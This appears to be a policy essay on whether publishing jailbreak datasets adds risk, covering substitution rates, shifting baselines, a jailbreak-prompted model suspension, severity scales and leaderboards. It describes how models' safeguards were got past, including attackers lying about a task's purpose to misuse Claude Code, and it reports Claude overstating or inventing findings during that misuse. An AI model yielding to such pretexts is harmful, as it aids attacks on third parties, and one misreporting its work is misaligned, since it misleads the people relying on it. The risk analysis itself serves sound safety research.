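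According to *How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?* (Raschka, 2026), the best open-weight model on 3 December 2026, China's Kimi K3.1 Pro, was 93 days behind the best publicly available closed models, meaning that a closed model had first reached the same score 93 days earlier. The best American open-weight model, Amazon's Ergo, was 177 days behind. The companies that make closed models may have reached these scores sooner with models they kept private.

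Other measures give different estimates of the gap. *Open-weight models*, by the research group Epoch AI, lists an average of about three months in October 2025 and four in May 2026 on Epoch AI's own index of general ability. For cybersecurity alone, Barry's *Open-weight AI models are 6-7 months behind on cyber* put GLM-5.3 further behind in October 2026. *How far behind are open models?*, an analysis of 17 benchmarks, found a gap of four to six months on public tests and eight to ten on private ones. One possible reason for the difference is contamination, which would make the gap on public tests look smaller if the makers of open-weight models had trained on more of the test items.

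In general ability, open-weight models trail the frontier by a few months, with no clear trend. By Raschka's figures, Llama 3.1 405B was 71 days behind at its release in 2024, DeepSeek-R1 was 130 days behind in early 2025, and Kimi K3.1 Pro was 64 days behind in November 2026. The gap has shrunk on some tests. The UK's AI Security Institute (AISI) measured a cybersecurity gap of six to ten months through most of 2025, and its paper *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?* puts the gap at four to seven months by mid-2026.

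Safeguards on open-weight models are often so weak that an attacker has little need for a jailbreak dataset. When AISI tested DeepSeek V4-Pro, the model occasionally refused a task but complied after a few repeat attempts. GLM-5.2 refused none of the offensive-cyber or dual-use-biology tasks in a test by the nonprofit SaferAI, according to The Next Web's *Open-weight AI caught the frontier on capability. On safety, it didn’t*. Fasano's team got past the safeguards of GLM-5.3, the successor to GLM-5.2, between 64% and 100% of the time with simple methods that failed against Anthropic's own protected models. Open-weight models can also be cheaper. One long simulated cyberattack cost AISI about $85 with Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.5 and an estimated $46 with GLM-5.2, which got about as far.

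All this strengthens the marginal-risk argument for many releases. A template that gets an older closed model to help with something GLM-5.3 will do anyway adds very little risk. The same is true of harmful answers that an open-weight model could write just as well. Uren (2026), in *Open-Weight Model Advances Make the Mythos Debate Moot*, extends this reasoning to closed models, arguing that there is little left to gain from debating access to Anthropic's most capable cybersecurity model.

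Even a few months' lead for the best closed models can matter a great deal. Epoch AI puts the average lead at four months and compares it to the difference between GPT-5 and GPT-5.5. In April 2026, AISI saw some of the largest jumps in cyber capability it had ever recorded in two closed models, one of them GPT-5.5. AISI describes the lead as preparation time, in which defenders can use the best closed models before attackers have anything similar without the safeguards. A public jailbreak that works on one of the best closed models would take away some of that time, provided attackers can access the model.

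Because open-weight models lag behind the best closed models, the added risk from publishing jailbreaks is concentrated in a small set of releases. A jailbreak adds little risk for tasks that open-weight models can already do. For tasks that only the newest closed models can do, it may add more risk than any jailbreak did in 2024, because those models can be used to do more damage. A research team that reports a low average across both kinds of task hides the risk from the second kind. Delaying publication may also reduce the risk. If an open-weight model will match today's best closed model in three to seven months, much of the extra risk from a template that targets the closed model should be gone by then.

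### A worked example

As a hypothetical example, suppose 10,000 people want to misuse a dataset. Without the release, 95% of them would find equally useful material elsewhere, so the release makes a difference for the other 500. If 2% of those 500 do harm because of it, the release causes 10 extra cases of harm.

If instead only 50% would have found an equivalent, the release makes a difference to 5,000 people and, at the same 2% rate, causes 100 extra cases.

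In general, if *N* is the number of would-be misusers, *s* the share who would find an equivalent anyway (the substitution rate) and *p* the share of the rest who succeed because of the release, then:

extra cases = *N* × (1 − *s*) × *p*

| Substitution rate (invented) | People for whom the release matters | Extra cases |
|---|---|---|
| 99% | 100 | 2 |
| 95% | 500 | 10 |
| 90% | 1,000 | 20 |
| 50% | 5,000 | 100 |

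When the share of people who could find the material elsewhere is high, small errors in estimating it greatly change the estimated harm. "Almost everyone could find this elsewhere" fairly describes both 99% and 95%, but 95% means five times as much harm, because 5% of people rather than 1% could not find it elsewhere.

The substitution rate can also decide whether the release does more good than harm. Suppose developers use the dataset to improve their safeguards, which cuts everyone's chance of success from 2% to 1.8%. With the release, all 10,000 people have the material and 180 succeed. Without it, only those who found an equivalent have material to use, and 2% of them succeed. At a substitution rate of 95%, that is 190 people, so publishing prevents 10 cases. At 50%, it is 100 people, so publishing causes 80 more. The break-even rate is 90%. Two teams could therefore agree on every benefit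 of the dataset and still reach opposite decisions because one assumed 95% and the other 85%.

Even a correct substitution rate can mislead if the substitute is worse than the dataset. Suppose that in the first case, without the improved safeguards, the 9,500 people who would have found something else succeed 2% of the time with what they find but 2.5% of the time with the dataset. That difference adds about 48 cases to the original 10. The argument therefore needs both parts of its second premise, that people can find a substitute and that it works about as well as the dataset.

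The formula could also overstate the risk. People who can't find an equivalent on their own are probably less skilled than those who can, so fewer than 2% of them may succeed even with the dataset. The formula counts a rude poem and a serious cyberattack as one case each, and it assumes a disputable baseline for what would happen without the release.

Neither the JailbreakBench statement nor the StrongREJECT statement gives a substitution rate, and the RedPhys checklist answer in effect assumes 100%. The one-hour standard comes closest because it specifies who is searching and for how long. A team could estimate this rate by asking people who haven't seen its dataset to find something that works as well, then counting how many succeed. The result would depend on the part of the record being tested. It would probably be close to 100% for plain seed requests, but could be close to zero for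 a new template that still works on a leading closed model.

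## Choosing the baseline, and how small risks add up

Estimating marginal risk requires choosing what to compare the release with. One assumption in the worked example was that some would-be misusers would find an equivalent "anyway", which could mean looking it up in a textbook, asking a free chatbot or copying it from last week's forum posts.

### Three baselines for one release

Suppose a team wants to publish a set of working attack templates, and we could count the serious cases of misuse in each of four worlds. The numbers are invented.

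| What people have | Cases per year | Increase once the templates are out |
|---|---|---|
| No modern AI, only search engines, books and experts | 20 | 100 |
| Today's public models and tools, but no published jailbreaks | 90 | 30 |
| The same, plus the jailbreaks others have already published | 115 | 5 |
| The same, plus the new templates | 120 | |

The marginal risk is 5, 30 or 100 cases, depending on the baseline. Only the 5 depend on this team's decision. The 30 are the combined effect of all published jailbreaks, and the 100 also include misuse of AI models that requires no jailbreak.

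*A Methodology for Quantitative AI Risk Modeling* (2025) first estimates how often a harm would occur without language models, largely from historical frequencies and past cases, and then estimates what the models add. This baseline also works for a finished harmful answer, because a tester can check whether someone could have written it using a library. But it is poorly suited to a jailbreak template, which does nothing without a model. Comparing the template with a world that has no models attributes everything the model can do to the template.

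The more common baseline is today's models and tools. The *International AI Safety Report* (2025) describes a high-level consensus that the risks of greater openness in AI should be judged against existing alternatives, such as closed models or other technologies. The result then depends heavily on when the comparison is made. Before OpenAI released its open-weight model gpt-oss-120b in August 2025, it tested the model's practical knowledge of dangerous biology. According to *Toward a Threat Actor Profiling Taxonomy for Pre-Release Risk Management* (2026), the model scored 1.2 percentage points below OpenAI's best closed model, and other leading open-weight models did about as well. Compared with those models, gpt-oss-120b added little. But the best models on the test came within five points of OpenAI's estimate for human experts, so the same release could look alarming compared with a world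 without AI.

Material that others have already published is the most lenient of the three baselines, and it changes whenever anyone publishes more. Once the templates in the example are published, the next team starts from 120 cases. Some publishers use different baselines for different parts of a release. The JailbreakBench statement compares its prompts with published attack code and its responses with what search engines return. That can be reasonable, but a reader can't add the results together because they are measured against different baselines.

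### What AI companies compare themselves with

AI companies also have to choose a baseline when they release models. Chen and Alaga (2025), in *Distinguishing Pre-AI and Post-AI Baselines in Marginal Risk Reporting*, describe two kinds. A pre-AI baseline excludes modern AI systems, for example by allowing only the technology of 2023. A post-AI baseline includes the most dangerous models already available. Chen and Alaga reviewed developers' safety policies and found them inconsistent about which baseline they used. They warn that under post-AI baselines, the risk each new model adds may look safe while the combined risk becomes unacceptable. They recommend that developers name their baseline, disclose more about what drives the risk, and prepare to reduce the total risk before it becomes unacceptable.

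One company can use both kinds of baseline. According to the Frontier Model Forum's *Risk Taxonomy and Thresholds for Frontier AI Frameworks* (2025), Anthropic compared a model's raw abilities with a fixed 2023 baseline, but could take competitors into account when deciding which safeguards to require. The Forum is an industry body whose members include Anthropic, OpenAI and Google.

In *Assessing Risk Relative to Competitors* (2025), Williams, Dreksler and colleagues at the Centre for the Governance of AI (GovAI), a London nonprofit, found that at least six of the 13 organizations with published safety frameworks by October 2025 referred in them, explicitly or implicitly, to risk relative to competitors. OpenAI's framework was among the most detailed. According to OpenAI's *Updating our Preparedness Framework*, the company may adjust its safeguards if a rival releases a high-risk system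 without comparable ones. It must first confirm that the risk has changed, judge that the adjustment won't meaningfully increase severe harm, and announce the adjustment publicly. Its safeguards must also remain more protective than the rival's.

Williams and colleagues doubt that a company can make these judgments well. It would have to measure a competitor's model accurately and find out how good the competitor's safeguards are, though some safeguards are confidential and companies struggle to evaluate even their own. The total risk from misuse would also stay level only under certain conditions:

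- Misusers know about the competitor's riskier model. If they don't, weakening a famous model gives them something they would otherwise have missed.
- Switching to the riskier model is easy. Moving from a closed model to an open-weight one may take computing power and skill.
- Using both models together gives no extra advantage. GovAI's team considers this unlikely, because two models can have complementary strengths.

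Even with perfect measurements, the least responsible company would set the baseline for everyone. A single company that dropped its safeguards could start a race to the bottom, and a series of small cuts to safeguards, each reasonable on its own, could have the same effect more slowly.

In February 2026, Anthropic replaced its clause on competitors with a new policy, which Williams and Freund analyze in *Anthropic's RSP v3.0*. They had thought the old clause created a perverse incentive, since a company that wanted to avoid pausing could argue that its marginal risk was small even when it wasn't. Axios reported in August 2026 that OpenAI was rewriting its framework (*OpenAI to rewrite its safety rules post-Hugging Face*), so OpenAI's clause may change too.

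### What carries over to datasets

Both GovAI's analysis and the paper by Chen and Alaga are about models, and only part of their reasoning applies to jailbreak data.

The worry about awareness applies fully. A template in an obscure repository is public, but a well-known research group that republishes it under a memorable name will bring it to people who would never have found it. The worry about combinations applies too, as it did to StrongREJECT's list of methods and its judge. The effort of switching methods matters less for text prompts, because trying a different one takes a few seconds. It matters for automated attacks, which someone has to install and run.

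The race to the bottom among research teams differs from the one among AI developers, because research teams have no safeguards to weaken and lose few customers by being careful. If they judge a release against what is already published, one anonymous forum user can lower the standard for all of them by posting more harmful material. Researchers under pressure to publish have a reason to accept "it's already published" as an excuse.

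Comparing against a baseline is much easier for datasets than for AI companies' safeguards. A company can't inspect a rival's private safeguards, but a team can download the jailbreaks its dataset supposedly duplicates and run both sets on the same model, which may take an afternoon. Dataset publishers so have less excuse than AI companies for guessing. Even among model developers, most evaluations still don't compare systematically with existing tools, according to the *Frontier Open-Weight AI Risk Management Framework* (2026).

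Some of GovAI's concerns barely apply to jailbreak datasets. GovAI points out in its brief that accidents, such as a chatbot giving bad health advice, increase with the number of people who use a weakly protected model. A file of attack prompts doesn't cause accidents of this kind. But a publisher can't recall a dataset, whereas a company that lowers the safeguards on a hosted model can raise them again later.

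### Twenty small steps

Suppose a conference accepts any jailbreak dataset that raises the risk of misuse by no more than 5% over its current level. Twenty teams submit datasets, one after another, and each raises the risk by exactly 5%. The conference accepts them all, and the risk rises to about 2.65 times its original level (1.05^20). The conference would have rejected a single dataset with the same total effect, because it would have raised the risk by 165%.

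The Frontier Model Forum calls this gradual escalation "risk creep". The test does not prevent it because each release becomes part of the baseline for the next. A publisher could exploit this by splitting one large release into several small ones.

A percentage limit also allows larger increases as the total grows. If harm starts at 100 cases a year and each dataset raises it by 5%, the first dataset adds 5 cases and the twentieth adds almost 13. Koessler and colleagues (2024), in *Risk thresholds for frontier AI*, make a related argument for stating increases in absolute terms, since a 5% rise in deaths from heart attacks is far worse than a 5% rise in deaths from shark attacks. A limit of 5 cases per dataset would slow the growth, but twenty datasets could still add 100 cases a year, doubling the original total.

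Real releases may not accumulate this way. The table starts from 100 cases and shows four invented patterns.

| How the releases combine | After 1 | After 10 | After 20 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Each adds 5% to the current level | 105 | 163 | 265 |
| Each adds 5 cases | 105 | 150 | 200 |
| Each adds 5 cases, and developers' fixes remove a fifth of the added cases before the next release | 105 | 122 | 125 |
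| Each adds half as many cases as the one before | 105 | 110 | 110 |

The bottom row describes overlap. If twenty templates all unlock the same model for the same people, the first does most of the damage and the twentieth does almost none. This is a good reason not to treat 2.65 as a forecast. It doesn't justify the 5% test, though, because when datasets overlap, the later ones no longer raise the risk by 5%. 2.65 is how much the test would allow, and the conference couldn't tell whether it was happening.

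The closest row probably depends on the data. Attack prompts for one commercial chatbot should overlap heavily, and the provider's fixes will disable some of them. Harmful answers on twenty different subjects overlap much less, and no fix removes them. The top row applies only if releases make one another more effective, or keep bringing in new misusers in proportion to those already active. That seems more likely for a mixture of templates, automated attack programs and tools for ranking the results than for ordinary collections of prompts.

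For AI models, too, researchers lack a good way to track total risk. In *Open Problems in Frontier AI Risk Management*, Ziosi, Plueckebaum and colleagues (2026) say that researchers have not yet worked out how to describe risk so that assessments stay comparable and also show how risk accumulates across the whole field. They warn that shifting baselines can hide a rise in absolute risk, and that companies that compare themselves with one another may get a false sense of safety.

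### Is "it was already out there" an excuse?

Some critics object to marginal reasoning even when the numbers are right. If a virus laboratory's security were so poor that it had a 1% chance each month of starting a pandemic, finding a second, equally careless laboratory wouldn't make the first one's conduct acceptable. People don't normally accept "others are doing it too" as a defense for endangering strangers, and these critics see no reason to make an exception for AI.

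Williams and colleagues note that biosecurity researchers, too, sometimes judge work by how much risk it adds. If several laboratories already work with a virus, one more may add little risk, whereas work on a new pathogen creates a new risk. But those laboratories are strictly regulated, so someone outside them monitors the total risk, while jailbreak research has no equivalent oversight.

A harder problem arises when several causes are together more than enough to produce a harm. GovAI's brief gives the example of a worker who spends a career in five asbestos mines, where exposure at any two would cause a fatal cancer. Each owner can correctly argue that the worker would have become ill without their mine. Each mine's marginal risk is therefore zero, even though the mines together cause the worker's death. Some courts would hold all five owners liable.

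The same can happen with jailbreak data. If five teams publish five templates that all work on the same model, each team can argue that attackers would have had a working template without theirs. Meta's 2025 framework for its AI models had a similar gap. A model reached the highest risk level only if a catastrophe "would not occur without this particular model", so two models that could each enable the same attack would both be rated below that level.

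Marginal reasoning also means taking other people's behavior as fixed. A team that asks what its release adds to what others have published doesn't consider what would happen if everyone agreed to hold back.

Defenders of marginal reasoning can reply that a lone researcher can't make that agreement. If four equivalent templates are already online, withholding the fifth protects nobody and deprives other researchers of what they would have learned. This reply is correct in that case. Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026) goes further and argues that one developer's restraint could make the world less safe, because the developers with the weakest protections would set the pace. That argument is much weaker for datasets. A team that withholds its templates can still publish its findings and warn developers privately, so its restraint doesn't leave less careful teams to lead the field.

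Defenders can also point to the drawbacks of a fixed old baseline. The Frontier Model Forum argues that a standard frozen in, say, 2023 would ignore changes in the threat that are unrelated to AI, and could handicap careful developers while others proceed with weaker safeguards. A fixed baseline for datasets could block a team from reprinting a jailbreak that everyone has had since 2024, because nobody had it in 2023.

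Much of this dispute disappears once it is clear who is deciding. A researcher with one dataset controls only that dataset and should mostly ask what it adds today. A conference, funder or hosting site makes a rule that hundreds of researchers will follow, so it should ask how much harm all those releases would do together, even if each one adds little.

### Keeping track of the total

Comparing each release with a fixed reference date shows how small increases in risk add up. Anthropic's current policy gives an example in a footnote to its threshold for new chemical and biological weapons, comparing a team using the model with a world that has only the best AI models of 2023. For jailbreaks, an organization could save a snapshot of the public prompts and attack programs on a given day and test every later dataset against it. In the conference example, these tests would show a 10.25% increase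 in risk over the snapshot by the second dataset and a doubling by the fifteenth. The snapshot shouldn't be the only basis for deciding releases, because a copy of last year's jailbreak would count as new if the snapshot was older.

A shared cap would limit the total directly. Safety engineers already use absolute limits. Ziosi's team cites the US aviation standard that failures which would prevent continued safe flight should occur no more than once in a billion flight-hours. But that limit applies to each hour of flight, so the expected number of accidents can rise with air traffic. A cap on jailbreak data would have to cover all releases together, and somebody would have to estimate the total, divide up the allowance and reject further releases once it ran out. The first teams to publish might use it up on trivial datasets. No one has the authority to enforce a cap on anonymous forums,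 although a large hosting site could try one for its own collection.

European transport regulators use a simpler rule, which requires a new system to be at least as safe overall as the existing state of the art. The Frontier Model Forum suggests that AI companies do something similar by keeping their standards as strict as the current norm and sharing enough information for others to do the same. The rule works best when the new system replaces an old one. A new dataset usually adds to the existing ones, so twenty datasets that are each "no worse than the last" can still increase the total risk.

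Reporting both baselines is the easiest remedy to adopt now. Under its current policy, Anthropic promises to acknowledge when a model poses significant absolute risk, even if the model adds little marginal risk. If a decision to go ahead relies heavily on a marginal-risk argument, the company's board and its Long-Term Benefit Trust must both approve the risk report. Williams and Freund welcome the reports but point out that the company still largely assesses itself.

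A dataset team could do the equivalent with two comparisons, one against a dated snapshot and one against the best material available on the day of release. Both can use the same test model, so the second adds little work. The team should also name the part of the record that each comparison covers. In *Intolerable Risk Threshold Recommendations for Artificial Intelligence*, Raman, Madkour and colleagues (2025) advise leaving a margin of safety in any threshold for estimation errors. This margin matters most for the comparison with current material, where a small error can recur with every release.

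Reporting both numbers accurately won't stop the total from rising. But if the first keeps growing while the second stays at 5%, a conference or hosting site can see that its rule is failing and tighten it. It couldn't do that if every team reported only the 5%.

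## Measuring how much a jailbreak adds

In June 2026, the US government forced Anthropic's newest models offline after learning of a jailbreak. Anthropic replied that other public models could already do what the jailbroken model had done. Neither side could cite an agreed way to measure how serious a jailbreak is, and Anthropic drafted a method soon afterwards.

### The Fable 5 suspension

On 9 June, Anthropic released Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5, which share one underlying model. Anthropic considers that model better at finding and exploiting software flaws than all but the most skilled humans. Mythos 5 has fewer safeguards, and only a small group of trusted organizations could use it, for defensive security work under Anthropic's Project Glasswing program. Fable 5 was for the general public, and its safeguards include classifiers, which are smaller AI systems that block dangerous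 requests. Before the launch, Anthropic, government testers and private firms had attacked these safeguards for thousands of hours without finding a universal jailbreak, one that unlocks a wide range of harmful work.

On the evening of 11 June, Amazon, a major investor in Anthropic, called the administration about a report in which its researchers had got past the safeguards. According to Axios' *How Amazon and the White House ended Anthropic's Fable* (2026), at least five other companies also called senior officials that evening or the next morning. An official told Axios that the administration then spoke with Anthropic for hours but failed to persuade it to withdraw the model. A source at Anthropic described a 1 p.m. call that gave the company 90 minutes to take down both models because of a "national security threat", with no further details. Late that afternoon, the government barred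 all foreign nationals from using either model, including US residents and Anthropic employees. The company could not reliably check nationality on the spot, so it switched both models off for everyone.

Anthropic's defense was that the jailbreak added little risk. In the demonstration it had reviewed, Fable 5 found a few minor, known flaws. Anthropic said in its *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* that other public models could find them too, without a jailbreak. If so, denying an attacker access to Fable 5 would not keep them from finding those flaws. Anthropic also argued that every company's safeguards have narrow weaknesses of this kind, so the same standard would stop nearly all new releases. Katie Moussouris, who heads Luta Security and read the report at Anthropic's invitation, told Axios that the researchers had asked what ordinary defenders would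 ask, and that the government's response seemed out of proportion.

The administration focused on how capable the model behind the safeguards was. An official told Axios that other models were not national security threats because none surpassed the bar Mythos had set. On that view, a flaw in Fable 5's safeguards matters more than the same flaw in a weaker model's. A source familiar with the government's thinking also accused Anthropic of a "lack of seriousness", saying the company had dismissed the finding as isolated and could have avoided the order by fixing the problem or pausing access.

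These officials spoke anonymously, and the order gave Anthropic no specifics, so outsiders can't examine their reasoning as closely as Anthropic's. But they had a point, because showing that other models can match the answers in a report doesn't establish what else the same method would unlock. If it had also unlocked the model's most advanced hacking abilities, attackers would have had no public substitute, and a few days' delay could have been harmful.

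Later tests supported Anthropic. Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026) reported that several less capable models, including the open-weight Kimi K2.7, could find the same flaws. It also disclosed that Fable 5 had in one case written code showing how to exploit a flaw, which was missing from the first statement. All eight other models that Anthropic named, including the much weaker Claude Haiku 4.5, could produce the same demonstration. Anthropic found that the method gave access only to routine defensive work. It ran these tests itself but reviewed the evidence with Amazon and the government. Anthropic also says that testers at the US Center for AI Standards and Innovation found both the old and the new safeguards extraordinarily strong.

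The published evidence therefore suggests that this jailbreak added very little risk. Officials may not have been able to know this on 12 June, when they had a report from a large cloud provider and Anthropic's assurance that the report was harmless.

The government let some US organizations use Mythos 5 again on 26 June and lifted the controls on 30 June. Fable 5 returned on 1 July with a new classifier that blocks Amazon's method more than 99% of the time. The classifier also blocks more harmless coding requests than before, which makes the model slightly less useful. Ordinary users had lost access to Fable 5 for 19 days because of a jailbreak that apparently gave attackers nothing new.

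### Anthropic's severity scale

In early July, Anthropic published a draft of its Cyber Jailbreak Severity (CJS) scale, which it is developing with Amazon, Microsoft, Google and other Glasswing partners. The scale covers only cybersecurity and rates findings as informational (CJS-0), low, medium, high or critical (CJS-4).

Measuring jailbreaks requires a scale because a jailbreak can get past a safeguard without reaching anything dangerous. Fable 5's classifiers deliberately block many requests that are probably harmless, so that fewer dangerous ones get through. Anthropic calls these extra blocked requests the safety margin. Some jailbreaks only unlock requests within this margin, and Anthropic puts Amazon's in this group. Others unlock one harmful task, and a universal jailbreak unlocks a whole class of them. A dataset that records only whether the model refused would count all of these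 as equal successes.

CJS scores a jailbreak on four axes. The last column of the table works out what publication would do to each score.

| Axis | What raises the score | Effect of publishing the jailbreak |
|---|---|---|
| Capability gain | It takes attackers further beyond the tools they already have | None directly |
| Breadth | The same method works on more targets, tasks or types of attack | None directly, though readers may discover new uses |
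| Ease of weaponization | Turning the method into a working attack takes less effort and less skill with language models | May rise if the release includes code that is ready to run |
| Discoverability | Attackers can obtain the method more easily | Can go from zero to the maximum |

A capability gain score of zero ends the assessment at CJS-0, however broad or famous the jailbreak is. The top score of 4 requires output that is at the level of a domain expert or greatly speeds up experts, and that would have severe consequences if misused. Unreliable output scores lower because, if only some of the answers work and it takes an expert to pick them out, the attacker still has to supply most of the expertise.

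Otherwise, the assessor adds up the four scores and converts the total into a level, which the assessor can then raise but not lower. The assessor might raise it because the jailbreak has already produced something severe, such as an unknown critical flaw in widely used software, because the developer has no quick fix, or because the jailbreak becomes much more dangerous when combined with other unfixed weaknesses.

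Each level is meant to be several times more serious than the one below. If the factor were five, for illustration, a critical jailbreak would be 125 times as serious as a low one. Adding points can produce such a scale if each point multiplies the risk. But a total can hide important differences. A secret method with a large capability gain could get the same level as a famous method with a small one. A researcher should be very reluctant to publish the first, while publishing the second again would change little. Anyone using CJS to decide on a release therefore needs the four separate scores as well as the level.

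Anthropic illustrates the scale with Log4Shell, a serious flaw in widely used software that became public in December 2021. In two of its hypothetical examples, a jailbroken model finds the flaw that month, when nothing else could, so the capability gain is substantial. In another example, a model finds the same flaw today. Every security scanner now detects it, so the gain is zero and the finding is rated CJS-0. The model does essentially the same thing in each case, but the rating changes because other tools can now detect the flaw.

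In 2025, the Frontier Model Forum called the choice of baseline an open question. Anthropic's draft measures what a jailbreak adds to the tools available today, including other AI models. That is sensible for deciding which jailbreak to fix first, but a moving baseline hides how much risk has built up. Anthropic's rules for Fable 5 use the same baseline. They aim to block searches for flaws that other widely available models can't easily find, and they class searches for easier flaws as low-risk. As competitors' models improve, the same request can move from blocked to low-risk.

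The rule against lowering a level gives some protection against a developer who wants to play down an embarrassing finding, but the developer can still argue at the outset that the capability gain is zero, which ends the assessment. Anthropic argued almost exactly that in June. It appears to have been right, but a company in its position would have had the same incentive to say so if it had been wrong. In *AI Jailbreak Disclosure Is Broken. Here's How to Fix It*, Gleave complains that developers listen to outside testers but dispute how severe the testers' findings are. Gleave leads FAR.AI, a nonprofit that tests models for many of these developers. A shared scale would make such disputes easier to follow, but someone other than the developer should check any score of zero.

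On the discoverability axis, a jailbreak that is already public gets the full score, so wide circulation makes it more severe. Researchers also cite wide circulation as a reason why publishing their data is safe. The two are compatible because CJS measures how dangerous the jailbreak is, while the marginal-risk argument concerns how much danger one more copy would add. A famous jailbreak that still works can be an emergency for the developer even if including it in a new dataset would add almost no risk.

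A team can also score a new jailbreak twice, first as if it stayed confidential and then as if it were public. If the score rises from medium to high, the increase is a rough estimate of the risk that publishing adds. This estimate doesn't account for the benefits of publishing, and it is only as accurate as the capability score.

### The Frontier Model Forum's proposal

In November 2026, the Frontier Model Forum proposed its own rating system. It grades jailbreaks on capability gain, scope and how easy they are to deploy, according to *New framework grades AI jailbreaks* (Ferreira, 2026). These criteria closely match Anthropic's first three axes, so the industry seems to be converging on what to measure. Because Anthropic belongs to the Forum, the similarity is unsurprising, and it is weaker evidence that the approach is right than independent agreement would be.

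Ferreira compares the Forum's system to CVSS, the standard severity score for software flaws. Resilient Cyber's *Do We Need a CVSS for AI Jailbreaks?* had already made the same comparison for Anthropic's draft in July. The comparison is helpful because CVSS gave software companies and their customers a common language for deciding what to repair first. But a severe flaw may never be attacked, so security teams use a separate system, EPSS, to estimate how likely attackers are to exploit each flaw. A jailbreak score likewise doesn't measure how likely attackers are to use the jailbreak. It also goes out of date faster than a CVSS score, because a new open-weight model can suddenly eliminate a capability gain.

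### From broken safeguards to useful answers

Most published studies measure how hard it is to break a model's safeguards, which is easier to test than how much a jailbreak helps an attacker. In July 2026, FAR.AI estimated how much an attacker would have to spend to reliably jailbreak four leading models into helping with chemical, biological or cyber attacks. *Introducing the AI Security Leaderboard* (2026) reports that xAI's Grok 4.5 and Google's Gemini 3.1 Pro could each be jailbroken for less than $300. FAR.AI did not reliably jailbreak Claude Fable 5 or OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol.

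In *AI Security Leaderboard* (2026), FAR.AI also counted how many of five dangerous subject areas each universal jailbreak worked in. Jailbreaks from random search tended to work in only one, while experts who combined techniques found many more that worked in at least three. This suggests that a small expert collection can be more sensitive to publish than a large automated one, and that a team should test a template outside the subject it was written for before calling it narrow.

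Gray Swan's *Frontier Hazard Tracker* reports the chance that a single attempt breaks a model's safeguards. In November 2026, the figure for chemical weapons was 1.4% for OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra and 5.7% for Google's Gemini 4 Neon. If attempts were independent, an attacker who made 100 of them at 1.4% would have about a 76% chance of succeeding at least once. Real attempts resemble one another, and a provider may close the account long before the hundredth, so the true figure is probably lower. The rate also doesn't measure whether the answer would help anyone make a weapon.

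When Souly's team built StrongREJECT in 2024, it also tested whether jailbreaks themselves make a model's answers worse. The team tried its 37 jailbreak methods on Dolphin, a model that answers harmful requests without a jailbreak. Since Dolphin had no refusals to overcome, any fall in its scores was due to the jailbreaks, and most of them made its answers substantially worse. The team also applied jailbreaks to questions from a general-knowledge exam, and many again reduced a model's performance. The methods that were best at overcoming refusals tended to reduce the quality of answers the most.

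A jailbreak can lower the quality of a model's answers, which matters for marginal risk because an attacker can choose between models. Suppose a closed model scores 90 out of 100 on a harmful task when nothing blocks it, and an open-weight model without safeguards scores 75. A jailbreak that lowers the closed model's score by 20 points leaves it at 70, so the attacker would do better with the open-weight model. A jailbreak that lowers it by only 5 points leaves it at 85, which is 10 points above the open-weight model. Both jailbreaks could have the same success rate, so a team that wants to know what its template adds has to compare the quality of the jailbroken answers with the quality of an open-weight model's answers to the same requests without the template.

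Newer results show that jailbreaks still reduce the quality of answers in some cases, but not all. In Hong's 2025 tests, small models couldn't follow the disguised requests, which is consistent with Souly's results. But the jailbreaks in FAR.AI's study reliably got current models to give operational help with some of the most severe kinds of misuse. Publishers therefore shouldn't assume that a working jailbreak produces poor answers, especially on a strong model.

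### From useful answers to real harm

Even good answers from a model may not help a person complete a task. *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology* (2026) reports a trial in which 153 novices were randomly assigned to attempt biology tasks in a real laboratory with or without help from AI models. The help made no significant difference to whether they completed a core set of tasks.

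This trial is better evidence than a benchmark score because the participants did the laboratory work themselves. It suggests that a jailbreak that unlocked similar advice in 2025 would not have turned many beginners into competent laboratory workers. But a trial of this size can miss a modest benefit, and the models tested are now more than a year old. The participants were also novices, whereas the top capability score in CJS depends on how much a jailbreak helps experts. An expert with the manual skills may gain a lot from one correct answer that a beginner couldn't use.

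Trials of an unrestricted model can give an upper bound on what a jailbreak adds, because a jailbreak can't normally make a model more helpful than it would be with no safeguards. If people gain nothing from the unrestricted model, they should gain nothing from a jailbroken version of it, so researchers don't need a separate trial for every jailbreak. They still need a new trial when models improve substantially.

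In cybersecurity, people have already used jailbroken models to do harm. Anthropic reported in November 2025 that a Chinese state-sponsored group had used its coding tool, Claude Code, against about 30 organizations and broken into a small number of them. The operators got past the safeguards by lying about the purpose of the work. Anthropic estimated that Claude did 80% to 90% of the work, although Claude sometimes overstated its findings or made things up. In February 2026, the security company Gambit Security reported that a hacker had overcome Claude's initial refusals and used it to steal data from Mexican government agencies.

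Neither report links the jailbreak to a published dataset, and no public account seems to have traced any misuse to one. Large-scale physical attacks are rarer still. The Belfer Center's *A Pre-mortem on The First Major AI-Enabled Terrorism Event* treats that event as still in the future.

The lack of a known link between serious attacks and published jailbreak datasets is mildly reassuring. Jailbreak data have been public for years, and if they were a main source of serious attacks, some investigator would probably have noticed. The state-sponsored hackers, at least, were skilled enough to devise their own approach. But investigators could easily miss a smaller contribution. A copied prompt looks the same whether the attacker found it in a dataset or on a forum, and attacks that use an open-weight model on a private computer leave no record for the developer to search.

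Providers could look for a connection between published datasets and misuse by comparing the prompts in confirmed misuse cases with public collections. Anthropic keeps Fable 5 customer data for 30 days to study jailbreaks, which makes this comparison possible for recent cases. A match would show only that the prompt was public, unless it had appeared in just one dataset. Even so, publishers would know more from a count of matches than they do now.

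### How long the danger lasts

Jailbreak data may still be harmful after a year or two, since an old public jailbreak has worked on a newer model. Gleave says simple public techniques broke two of the four leading models FAR.AI tested. Software can now turn published attack papers into runnable tests, so leaving the code out of a paper delays misuse less than it once did. A written description that few people could use in 2024 may now be enough to run the attack.

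The finished answers in a jailbreak dataset tend to add less risk over time, for the same reason that the Log4Shell rating fell. The instructions may still work, but the dataset gives little advantage once open-weight models can write them too.

A jailbreak template can become more dangerous with age because it unlocks whatever the target model can do. Suppose a template from 2024 got a chatbot to write a crude phishing email. If it still works on a 2026 model that can build complete cyberattacks, its capability gain is much larger than it was at publication. Even a risk assessment that was accurate then would now understate the danger.

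Holding a template back until open-weight models catch up with the model it targets may not be enough, because a stronger closed model will usually be available by then, and the template may work on that too. A team that waits six months should therefore test the template again on the newest closed models before releasing it. It should also test small variations, since changing a few words can make a prompt work again after a developer has blocked it.

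## Removing sensitive content before release

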